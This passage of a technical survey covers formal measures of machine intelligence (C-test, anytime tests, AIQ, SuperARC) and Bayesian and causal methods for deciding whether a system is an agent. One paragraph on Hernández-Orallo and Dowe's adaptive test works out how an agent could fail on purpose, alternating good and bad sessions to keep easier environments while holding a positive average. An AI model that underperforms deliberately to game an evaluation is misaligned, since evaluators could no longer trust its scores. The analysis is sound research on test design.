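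For example, let the vocabulary be "left pressed", "right pressed", "light green" and "light red", where the two buttons exclude each other and so do the two colours. A learner has seen that pressing left is correct when the light is green. The policy "left pressed" has a weakness of 3, because it is compatible with green, with red, and with no mention of colour. The policy "left pressed, light green" has a weakness of 1. Both fit the example, but only the weaker policy still works if left turns out to be correct under a red light too. A programming language could have a one-letter command for the narrow policy, which would make it the shorter of the two without changing its weakness. Bennett proves that if all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely, no other rule for choosing between policies is more sample-efficient.

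Weakness depends on the choice of vocabulary, which creates much the same problem as the choice of machine did before. Suppose "press left when the light is green" and "press left when the bell rings" both fit all the examples. Neither policy contains the other, so how weak each one is depends on how many further facts can accompany it. If we add to the vocabulary several facts about the bell that can be true only when the light isn't green, the bell policy gets weaker while the light policy stays the same. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely also depends on the vocabulary, which determines what tasks there are.

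Bennett can answer that a system's body determines its vocabulary, so the theorist doesn't choose it. But then two systems with different bodies have no shared vocabulary in which to compare their policies. Bennett's later definition instead calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This definition needs no weights, but it can't rank the rememberer and the planner if each succeeds at a task the other fails.

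*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) partly supports Bennett. It argues that the simplicity of a single hypothesis depends on the language, since any hypothesis that is simple in one language is not simple in some other language we could design. But it defends a robust kind of simplicity for whole classes of hypotheses, based on their capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns of data a class can fit. This defense doesn't extend to the Legg–Hutter weights, because they apply to individual environments.

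### A reward derived from complexity

The score also takes the reward as given. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, proposes to derive it from the environment. The user specifies only which resource to count, such as program length, execution time or energy, and the resulting "intervention complexity" serves as the reward. McCane then measures intelligence by how close the agent comes to the best possible performance and how quickly it improves with experience.

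Intervention complexity is computable in polynomial time if the resource is the number of actions, but uncomputable without an oracle if the resource is program length. So McCane's proposal replaces an arbitrary reward with a choice among complexity measures, and a user who picks program length also has to pick a machine.

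## Intelligence tests that charge for computing time

Human intelligence evolved by natural selection, which can only favour a trait that makes a difference within nature's limited time and resources. In the LessWrong post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Vanessa Kosoy infers that it must be possible to measure intelligence with limited computation. The Legg–Hutter score doesn't allow this, because its environments come from programs with no limit on running time, and simulating even one could take longer than any tester can wait. Kosoy calls this the verifiability problem.

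Averaging over many environments doesn't help, because the expected running time is infinite. Let $B(n)$ be the longest running time of any $n$-bit program that eventually finishes. A random program is this longest-running one with probability $2^{-n}$, so that program alone adds $2^{-n}B(n)$ steps to the expected running time. This amount grows without limit as $n$ increases, because $B(n)$ is a version of the "busy beaver" function, which outgrows every computable function, including $2^n$.

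The argument from evolution is limited, though. Natural selection compared rival animals in one environment, which physics ran without any extra computation, rather than averaging over all computable environments. That suggests some useful evidence of intelligence takes little computation to get, but the evidence might be no more than a noisy comparison. Kosoy considers replacing Solomonoff's distribution with the closest one that limited resources can handle, but is not convinced that this would be conceptually right. By then, other researchers had built tests that penalize environments for computing time.

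### Letter series graded by Levin complexity

The oldest of these is the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced in 1998. It consists of letter series like those in an IQ test, each graded by its Levin complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give these examples:

- Complexity 9: a, d, g, j (the next letter is m)
- Complexity 12: a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the next letter is g)

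The easier series moves forward three letters at a time. The harder one alternates between a series that runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward two letters at a time (a, c, e), so a program that generates it has to specify more.

In the C-test, $Kt$ measures the difficulty of an item. The tester picks items from a range of difficulties, and unlike complex environments in the Legg–Hutter score, harder items don't have to count for less. The test also excludes any series with a second explanation nearly as simple as the best one. This makes the right answer less debatable and reduces the dependence on the reference machine, because a shift of a bit or two in complexity can't make a rival explanation the simplest.

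Calculating these grades takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that grading a series whose program had 15 symbols required running more than two trillion programs.

People's scores on the C-test correlate strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. In 2003, however, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measures only part of intelligence. The test-taker's actions don't change the series, so the test doesn't measure exploration or planning.

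### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's replacement uses interactive environments. They wanted one test for people, animals and machines of any ability and speed. They also wanted the tester to be able to stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which would improve the longer the test ran. They call this an anytime test.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe charge each environment for its slowest response:

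$$Kt^{\max}(\mu, n) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t_{\max}(p, n)\,\}$$

Here $p$ ranges over the programs for the environment $\mu$, and $t_{\max}(p,n)$ is the longest time $p$ can take to respond in any of the first $n$ rounds, whatever the agent does. Without the limit $n$, the complexity could be infinite. For example, an environment that checks whether the current round number is prime responds more and more slowly as the number grows.

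This definition solves the simulation part of the verifiability problem. If an environment has a complexity of 30 and its best program is 10 bits long, that program never takes more than $2^{20}$ steps (about a million) to respond.

Many environments are useless for a test even if they are fast, because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require that, from any point, at least two ways of acting over the next $n$ rounds lead to different total rewards. An agent can still make an irreversible mistake, but its later actions must continue to affect its reward. The test therefore excludes Leike and Hutter's "hell", where the reward is zero forever, although an agent's prior can still include it. Many positions in draughts also fail the requirement because every move loses, but giving more points for losing slowly could fix this.

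Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a random player must average zero in the long run. The agent has a fixed time in each environment, and its score is its average reward per action. A random player could exploit this by stopping as soon as its average was positive, so when an agent stops early, the test counts only its earlier moves. For example, if an agent makes 40 moves in the first quarter of a session and then stops, only the first ten count.

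The test itself is a short loop:

1. Start at complexity level 1, with a session length of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment at about the current level, let the agent act until the session ends, and record its average reward $r$.
3. Multiply the level by $1 + r/2$ and the session length by 1.5, then go back to step 2.
4. When the test stops, report the average of all the recorded rewards.

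The test moves to a harder environment after a good result and to an easier one after a bad result. It starts with microseconds, so the tester doesn't need to know beforehand how fast the agent is.

Speed strongly affects the score. Suppose a person needs four seconds per move. The first 38 sessions are shorter than that, so the person scores zero in all of them. A 20-minute test has time for 49 sessions, so even perfect play in the remaining 11 would give a score of only 0.22. Speed matters less in a longer test, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say, but the effect fades slowly. After a full day, the same person could score at most 0.37. They allow a later starting point if the tester knows something about the agent, and they define another version that counts moves instead of seconds.

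The adaptation also creates an incentive to fail on purpose, since failure brings back easier environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe counter this by making the drop in level depend on how bad the result is. But a perfect session multiplies the level by 1.5 and a session with a reward of −2/3 multiplies it by 2/3, so an agent that alternates between the two stays at the same level with an average reward of 1/6. It can keep doing this until the test runs out of unused easy environments.

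A strong agent, by contrast, soon reaches levels that take too much computation to grade. If it earned 0.5 in every session, it would reach level 87 after 20 sessions. Exhaustive search could not find $Kt^{\max}$ at that level, given how much computation the 15-symbol programs required. The test can use any computable complexity measure, and its designers suggest preparing a pool of graded environments in advance. For games, they would accept the number of rules as a rough substitute.

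### Twenty people and a learning algorithm

The experiments used a simpler test. An agent moves between randomly linked cells. Two objects, called Good and Evil, move through the same cells in a repeating pattern and leave rewards behind, positive for Good and negative for Evil. The best strategy is to predict where Good will go next.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) first gave the test to software in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*. They tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. In one environment with eight cells and 10,000 steps, a random agent averaged zero, an agent that followed Good got close to 0.5, Q-learning reached about 0.63, and an "oracle" that could see Good's next move reached about 0.83. Over several hundred environments, complexity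 behaved as a measure of difficulty for learners should: Q-learning did worse as complexity increased, while the other agents' scores barely changed.

*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) then compared people with Q-learning. The participants were 20 PhD students and staff from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Each did seven exercises of 20 to 80 steps, with three cells in the first exercise and nine in the last. The full set of 350 steps took roughly 20 minutes. Coloured squares and neutral symbols represented the cells and objects, so nobody could recognise Evil by its appearance. Q-learning did the same 140 exercises.

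| | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Correlation of reward with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.26 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.44 |

The difference between the means for people and Q-learning was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.51). Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and took the result as a sign that the test wasn't general enough.

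Q-learning had some advantages. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings and kept the best. They could also reset it between exercises, whereas people carry over habits. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, a later review by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, adds that the environments were small enough for the algorithm's table to cover and that Good and Evil never reacted to the player. The exercises were also unrelated, so people couldn't apply what they learned in one to another. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Harder exercises might not have helped people, who already found some of the patterns very difficult.

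The experiment provides little evidence about Levin complexity, because the researchers didn't use that measure. They compressed the pattern of Good's and Evil's moves with a standard file-compression method and counted the characters left. This method finds repetition but misses most other regularities, and it doesn't account for running time. The sessions also had fixed lengths and didn't adapt to the player. This particular class of environments failed, and a better measure of each environment's complexity wouldn't have added the missing social interaction or the chance to reuse knowledge.

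### Sampling programs instead of grading environments

Legg and Veness draw environment programs at random instead of grading environments, so the weights are built into the sampling. They let the agent interact with each environment and average the rewards to get a score they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Its drawback is that the tester knows the length of one program for each environment but never the environment's complexity.

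The test uses BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as its reference machine and adds an instruction for random output. A random bit determines whether the sign of all the rewards is reversed, so a random agent scores zero. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in any round and any that never responds. About 90 per cent of programs stay within the limit.

With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected. From lowest score to highest, they were the random agent, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning in order of sophistication, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape gave qualitatively the same results. But these were small changes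 to one machine, and Legg and Veness accept that a very different machine could give different results.

Without the step limit, the procedure would estimate a score weighted by the total probability of all programs for each environment, as in Solomonoff's measure. With the limit, it estimates

$$\frac{\sum_{p:\ t(p)\le 1000} 2^{-|p|}\, V_p}{\sum_{p:\ t(p)\le 1000} 2^{-|p|}}$$

where $t(p)$ is the slowest response of program $p$ and $V_p$ is the agent's expected reward with it. This is a time-bounded version of Solomonoff's weighting. It is neither $Kt$ nor a speed prior, because time costs nothing up to 1,000 steps and rules the program out beyond that.

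Suppose a 15-bit program takes 512 steps and a 20-bit program takes 32. The AIQ gives the shorter one 32 times as much weight, as $2^{-K}$ would if these were the shortest programs for their environments. Under $Kt^{\max}$, their complexities are 24 and 25, so the shorter one gets only twice the weight. A third program, with 10 bits and $2^{20}$ steps, would have the most weight of the three under $K$, 1/64 of the 15-bit program's weight under $Kt^{\max}$, and none in the AIQ.

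The limit can't distort the results very much in this case. Rewards range from −100 to 100, so if an agent scores 50 on the 90 per cent of programs that pass, its score on all programs must lie between 35 and 55. Legg and Veness also tried a higher limit and saw no measurable effect. The distortion could be much larger on a machine where slow programs were more common.

### Charging the agent

Apart from the clock in the anytime test, all of these penalties for computing time apply to the environment. Kosoy treats the computation needed to run the agent as the efficiency problem, which is independent of the verifiability problem. Either the agent or the environment can be impractically slow to compute while the other is fast.

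Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that this makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, because exhaustive search would then be an acceptable method. They concede that some problems seem beyond a dull agent no matter how much time it has. Because a single score can't distinguish a slow, clever agent from a quick, dull one, they suggest giving the test both with and without taking time into account.

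Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) includes the agent's computational limits in the definition of intelligence. It builds on Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which defines the ideal agent as the best program a given computer can run. The agent gets a fixed number of steps per round and a fixed number of bits to hold both its code and its working memory. If it hasn't chosen an action in time, a default action is taken for it. It may also rewrite its own code each round, within the same limits. The most intelligent agent is the program with the highest expected utility among all programs within these limits.

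These limits exclude both usual extremes. A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search is short but exceeds the time limit, and a giant lookup table is fast but exceeds the memory limit. The best agent within the limits is a program that a computer could run. Finding it is still hard, because the definition averages over a universal prior, which puts no limit on how slow environments can be. Orseau and Ring thus solve the efficiency problem but not the verifiability problem.

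They then remove the boundary between agent and environment. In their final version, the environment computes the agent, so it determines how much computing the agent can do, and no separate time limit is needed. The only limit is on the length of the agent's initial program. They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial patch has to detect and avoid them.

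An environment that can read the agent's code can base rewards on which agent it contains. For every agent, there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives every other agent full reward. Such an environment must contain a description of that agent, so under a weight of $2^{-K}$, the environments that single out simple agents get the most weight. Kosoy considers the framework too general unless the environments are restricted.

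Under a fixed time limit, an agent gets no credit for using only one per cent of its time. Ben Goertzel's "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" (2010) instead divides an agent's performance by the computing effort behind it. It averages over whatever distribution of environments and goals the user supplies, so it doesn't require any particular measure of complexity.

Division is a severe way to charge for effort. Take three invented agents:

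| Agent | Performance | Steps | Performance / steps | Performance / log₂ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.080 |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 2,000 | 0.00045 | 0.082 |

Dividing performance by the number of steps puts the nearly useless agent far ahead. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of steps, which is how $Kt$ counts time, reverses the order. The ranking here therefore depends as much on the choice of divisor as on the agents' performance. Neither divisor is obviously correct, and an engineer who pays for every step might well prefer the first.

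### Compression and search time

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) again uses sequences, as the C-test did, but grades them by probability. It estimates the Solomonoff probability of a short string by running a very large number of tiny Turing machines and counting how often they output that string. Researchers know the longest time any machine this small can run before halting, so they can identify the ones that never halt. The coding theorem then converts the probability into an estimate of $K$.

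The method cuts longer strings into blocks and adds up the estimated complexities of the distinct blocks, plus the logarithm of how often each one occurs. If a block with a complexity of 20 bits appears eight times, it contributes 23 bits instead of 160. Patterns that extend across many blocks are harder to detect. For example, a short program can generate a long run of the digits of π, but the method would rate them as almost random.

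The main test gives a language model 100 short binary sequences and asks for a formula that reproduces each one. A correct formula scores up to 1 point, depending on how well it compresses the sequence. A formula that only lists the positions of the 1s scores at most 0.1, and one that prints the sequence outright scores at most 0.01. ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, averaging 0.042. It reproduced every sequence, but only by listing positions. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-4.5, all since superseded, got every sequence wrong and scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues assign their own method a perfect score and conclude that newer models are worse than older ones at this kind of abstraction.

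That conclusion is hard to accept from these numbers alone. All three models could easily have scored higher by copying out their input. The newer models may have scored zero because they attempted real formulas and made mistakes, or because something in the prompt misled them, and we can't distinguish these explanations from a lack of ability using the score. The models also did much better with sequences of integers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorised sequences, and they may be right, but the choice of machine matters most for short strings, and a formula that is natural in arithmetic isn't necessarily short on a tiny Turing machine.

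SuperARC doesn't penalize long running times. Among machines of the same size, one that prints a string after a million steps counts as much as one that prints it after ten. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto make time the central quantity. They argue that an agent benefits from past experience by finding solutions to new tasks sooner. With unlimited time, a system that had learned nothing could use brute force to solve any task with a checkable answer.

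Relevant information can greatly shorten the blind search behind Levin complexity. Finding a 50-bit program that runs for $2^{10}$ steps takes about $2^{60}$ steps. If past data shorten the program's description by 30 bits, the search takes about $2^{30}$ steps, or about a billion, because each bit of relevant information halves the time. Achille and Soatto relate the best possible speed-up to the algorithmic information in past data, a quantity defined through $K$.

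A tester can time the trained agent with a clock, without simulating any slow environments. Comparing that time with the untrained search's time is harder, because nobody can run the search for $2^{60}$ steps. The tester has to calculate the search time from the length of the shortest suitable program, which nobody knows for most interesting tasks.

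## Deciding whether a system is an agent or a device

A test can measure how reliably a system reaches a result without settling whether the system is trying to reach it. A falling stone, for example, reaches the ground every time without trying to. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated the question as one about how observers explain a system. An observer who takes the "physical stance" predicts the system from the laws of physics and what it is made of. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" treats the system as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act sensibly on them. Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into competing hypotheses and use observed behaviour to calculate the probability that a system is an agent.

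Three examples from Dennett illustrate the distinction. Saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat could count as either a device or an agent, because "start heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent because it is much easier to describe by its goal than by its weights, yet it can choose a move without any search, so it is as reactive as the thermostat. By this definition, a system can be an agent even if nothing inside it plans.

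### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

Each hypothesis is a weighted average of many predictors. If $x$ is the record of what the system observed and $y$ the record of what it did, then

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

where $d$ runs over devices, $u$ runs over utility functions, and $\pi_u$ is the policy of an agent that pursues $u$. The two mixtures start with a probability of one half each, so Bayes' rule gives

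$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

A device directly gives a probability for each action. For an agent, the observer must first work out which actions are best for the goal $u$ in the environment. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent picks uniformly at random from the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the rest. Because $\varepsilon$ is unknown, they average over all values from 0 to 1.

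Suppose there are four possible actions and exactly one is best at each step. Ten perfect moves have a probability of 1/11 under the right goal, and a single mistake at a particular step lowers this to 1/330. Guessing at random gives any sequence of ten moves a probability of about one in a million. An agent can therefore make several mistakes and still look like an agent.

### A device can contain a planner

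The result depends on the weights. For devices, Orseau and colleagues first consider Solomonoff's prior, which gives a device with an $\ell$-bit description the weight $2^{-\ell}$. This prior covers every program, including programs that plan. Take a planning program of $c$ bits and add the description of a goal $u$. The result is a device that behaves exactly like the agent with that goal, and its description is only $c$ bits longer than the goal's. If goals have weights $2^{-\ell(u)}$, it follows that

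$$M_d(y \mid x) \ge 2^{-c} M_g(y \mid x)$$

so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long the observer watches. This is the argument behind the invariance theorem, with the planner as the interpreter.

Odds of $2^{300}$ to 1 would still amount to near certainty, so a limit of this kind doesn't make every agent look like a device. But $c$ depends on the reference machine, not on the system. If the machine needs only two bits to call a planner, no behaviour can have more than an 80 per cent probability of coming from an agent. The limit is also the same for every goal. AlphaGo's weights take up millions of bits, but "plan how to win at go" is a device too, so the agent hypothesis can lead the device hypothesis by at most $c$ bits, the same maximum as for a program that walks to a balloon.

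The argument requires a computable planner. Orseau and colleagues also mention a version that compares the system with AIXI under every computable reward function. No device can copy AIXI exactly, so the limit doesn't apply to this version, but no real system can behave exactly like AIXI either.

### Charging only the devices for time

To weaken the interpreter argument, Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for devices. A device that contains a planner then gets less weight the longer the planner takes to run. The agent hypothesis gets no such penalty, because the weight of a goal depends only on its length.

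This creates the opposite problem. Any deterministic device $d$ can be redescribed as an agent whose utility is 1 whenever it does what $d$ would do, and 0 otherwise. Calculating this utility means running $d$, but running time doesn't add to the complexity of the agent description. A slow device can therefore be less complex when described as an agent that "wants" to behave like it. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent, and suggest lowering the weight of a goal from $2^{-\ell(u)}$ to, for example, $2^{-2\ell(u)}$.

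Two hypothetical systems show how these choices affect the classification. The "goal-seeker" has a 50-bit goal. Describing it as a device takes the goal plus a 300-bit planner that runs for $2^{40}$ steps. The "slow reflex" is a 100-bit device that also runs for $2^{40}$ steps, and its simplest goal, copying that device, takes 110 bits. The table gives the complexity of each description in bits, counting time as in $S_{Kt}$ and ignoring the small allowance for an agent's mistakes. Each system is classified as an agent or a device according to which description has the lower complexity.

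| What counts | Goal-seeker as device | Goal-seeker as agent | Slow reflex as device | Slow reflex as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 350 | 50 | 100 | 110 |
| Length, plus time for devices | 390 | 50 | 140 | 110 |
| The same, with goal length doubled | 390 | 100 | 140 | 220 |
| Length, plus time for both | 390 | 90 | 140 | 150 |

When the complexity measure counts computation time only for devices, the slow reflex is classified as an agent, and doubling the goal length makes it a device again. When the measure counts time for both devices and agents, the differences are 300 bits and 10 bits, the same as when it ignores time. A speed prior therefore affects the distinction only if agents' planning time is not counted. If it is counted, a device can include a copy of the planner, which adds only the planner's length to its complexity.

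Counting running time for devices but not for agents affects the comparison. On the machine where a planner takes two bits, the goal-seeker's lead as an agent falls to 2 bits if length alone counts, but only to 42 bits if devices' running time counts too. A machine can have a short code for a planner, but the planner's search still takes $2^{40}$ steps.

Doubling the goal length is harder to defend. If the goal-seeker has a more elaborate goal of 500 bits, its complexity is 1,000 bits as an agent and only 840 as a device, so a system that does plan is classified as a device because its goal is complicated. The penalty can also be too small. A 20-bit reflex that runs for $2^{45}$ steps has a complexity of 65 bits as a device. If the goal of copying it takes 30 bits, its complexity as an agent is 60 bits even after doubling, so the reflex is classified as an agent.

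One possible justification for the factor of two is that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts the length of a device twice, so doubling the length of goals treats devices and goals alike. With that prior, the goal-seeker with the 500-bit goal is again classified as an agent, because it scores 1,000 bits as an agent and 1,640 as a device. But the slow reflex scores 220 bits as an agent and 240 as a device, so it is again wrongly classified as an agent. Orseau and colleagues don't derive the factor of two, and under either version of the speed prior it misclassifies at least one of these cases.

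It is also debatable whether the complexity measure should ignore the computation that planning requires. An observer who knows that a system's goal is to win at go can't predict its next move without being able to play go. Orseau and colleagues mention a prior that depends on the observer's own computing limits and background knowledge. Ignoring the computation is a reasonable approximation for an observer who is already a strong player, but not for a beginner.

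### The triangle and the four balloons

The experiments with the yellow triangle used neither a Solomonoff prior nor a speed prior. The agents' only possible goals were the four balloons, and the researchers calculated the best moves towards each one from every position on the map.

The devices were much more limited. A device's action could depend only on what was in the cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of four balloons) and on its last action. That gives 24 contexts and, with four possible actions in each, $4^{24}$ (about 280 trillion) deterministic devices. The mixture learns a separate set of action probabilities for each context. The first time a context comes up, every action has a probability of 1/4. If the system then keeps taking the same action in that context, that action's probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on.

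Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the whole sequence of moves. A lower value means a better prediction, and an increase of 2.3 means the assigned probability was about ten times smaller.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
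| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon by a poor route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Changing goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The poor route favours an agent by about 98,000 to 1, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

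For the triangle that changed goals, the agent hypotheses allowed a switch to another goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. The path favoured an agent only when this option was included. Without it, the agent mixture scored 92.14, which favoured a device by about a trillion to one.

The posterior probability also only compares the two explanations, so it can be high even when both are poor. For the 100-step random walk, guessing among the four actions would have scored 138.63, better than both mixtures, yet the formula still gives a 92 per cent probability that the system is a device. For the 25 steps of running in circles, guessing would have scored 34.66, better than the agent mixture.

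These results are evidence that the method can distinguish a simple reflex from the pursuit of a known goal. They don't cover harder cases, because the devices had no map and too little memory to contain a planner, and the agents couldn't have goals such as staying away from walls. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that the only tests were in small grid worlds.

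### Goals that fit any behaviour

With a larger set, the agent mixture would include some goals that fit whatever the system does. The extreme case is a constant reward, which makes every action optimal. This goal might seem to be the best explanation of everything, since it is very simple and no behaviour contradicts it.

In Orseau and colleagues' formula, however, the agent chooses among tied actions with equal probability. An agent with a constant reward therefore moves at random, and its goal predicts any particular ten moves no better than guessing does. A goal that picks out the right move each time gives the same ten moves about 95,000 times the probability, which is enough to make up for 16 extra bits of description. Nearly constant rewards have the same weakness wherever most actions are tied.

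The problem does arise for definitions that only require each action to be among the best. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that under such a definition everything is an agent with a constant utility. This description makes no false predictions only because it doesn't predict which action the system will take. The paper therefore defines a "non-trivial" agent as one that also changes its behaviour in response to at least some change in how the rest of the world works.

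A goal that fits one behaviour too closely is a bigger problem than a goal that fits every behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment. In their construction, any departure from the policy immediately makes success impossible, much like the "hell" that Leike and Hutter used to control AIXI. McGregor, who also worked on the 2018 paper, and his co-authors present the theorem as a challenge to the Bayesian method. In their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether agents can be separated from non-agents in this way even in principle.

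The theorem proves that such a goal exists but doesn't specify its length. A goal that spells out a device's behaviour has to include a description of the device, so it is normally more complex than the device itself if the complexity measure counts the same things for both. The slow reflex was classified as an agent only when the measure counted different things for the agent and the device. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank one attribution above another. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of how to act well with limited resources.

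*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem without using a complexity measure. It lets the utility function depend only on chosen features of the world, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese, and not on the mouse's actions. The utility function then cannot express the goal of doing exactly what the system did, unless the chosen features reveal its actions. A language model's output text is one such feature, and the paper warns that measuring goal-directedness towards it would not be very informative.

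### Agents that make mistakes

The 2018 model treats every wrong action as equally likely, but people make some mistakes more often than others. An average chess player who is trying to win often misses a long combination but rarely gives away the queen for nothing. The model will therefore underestimate how well the goal of winning explains the player's moves. More generally, the method may conflate having a goal with pursuing it almost optimally.

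MacDermott and colleagues use a model in which worse actions are less likely. In a single decision, the probability of an action with expected utility $v$ is proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $\beta$ represents competence. At $\beta = 0$ the system acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches always choosing the best action. They find the $\beta$ that best predicts the system's behaviour, then measure how much better the model predicts that behaviour than random guessing does.

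For example, a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure detects systematic influence in either direction.

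This helps with small and large mistakes but not with false beliefs. If the mouse wrongly thinks the cheese is on the left, it will go left every time, and a model based on the true position can't distinguish this from a wish to avoid cheese. The 2018 framework partly addresses this, since the environment used to calculate the best actions can represent an agent's uncertain and imperfect beliefs, but the experiments used the true map. Letting the observer choose the beliefs as well as the goal would also make it easier to find a strained explanation for any behaviour.

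### What the system would do in a different world

All these calculations use only what a system does in the world as it is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on an icy floor goes right because the cheese is there 90 per cent of the time. An experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, it counts as an agent.

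Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the earlier method. First, some systems have so few possible behaviours that a goal can't shorten the description. A single yes-or-no choice, for example, takes one bit to write down. Second, a system may be optimal by accident, like a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

The objection about simple choices holds for a single decision, but it weakens if the observer can watch many decisions with different inputs. The rock that blocks a pipe is also a smaller problem than it seems, because the Bayesian method would call it an agent only if "it wants to block the pipe" were a better explanation than "it does nothing", and "it does nothing" is about as short as a device description can be. But a complicated device that is optimal by accident could be mistaken for an agent, and only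 an experiment could tell the two apart.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also argues that behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent, and gives the example of an excellent poker player who loses because of bad cards. This example counts against measures based only on results. The Bayesian method evaluates the player's choices given what the player could see, so it can recognise good play in a losing game.

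Under the causal test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the training process is an agent but the finished policy isn't. AlphaGo's frozen policy network isn't an agent by this standard either, because it would keep playing for more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. Orseau and colleagues, however, consider it one of the clearest examples of an agent.

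This test needs no prior over programs, so it avoids the choice of complexity measure. Instead, the researcher has to choose which variables to include and be able to change how they work. If the model leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the test will identify one of that variable's causes as the goal. A comment on the blog version of *Discovering Agents* adds that a supposed mechanism may exist only in the researcher's model if nobody can intervene on it or observe it except through its effects.

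### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They take four conditions from earlier work and find an outside commitment in each:

- An agent has a boundary, but someone has to decide where it lies. A stick in a person's hand may or may not count as part of the person.
- It is the source of its own actions, which depends on the variables in the causal model.
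- It has a goal, but even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° can be said to want exactly that.
- It adapts to its inputs, but a fixed rule that maps inputs to actions counts as adaptive only if any change of output will do.

Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly conclude that we can objectively measure how well a formal model fits a system, but not how goal-directed the system is. They ask, for example, whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

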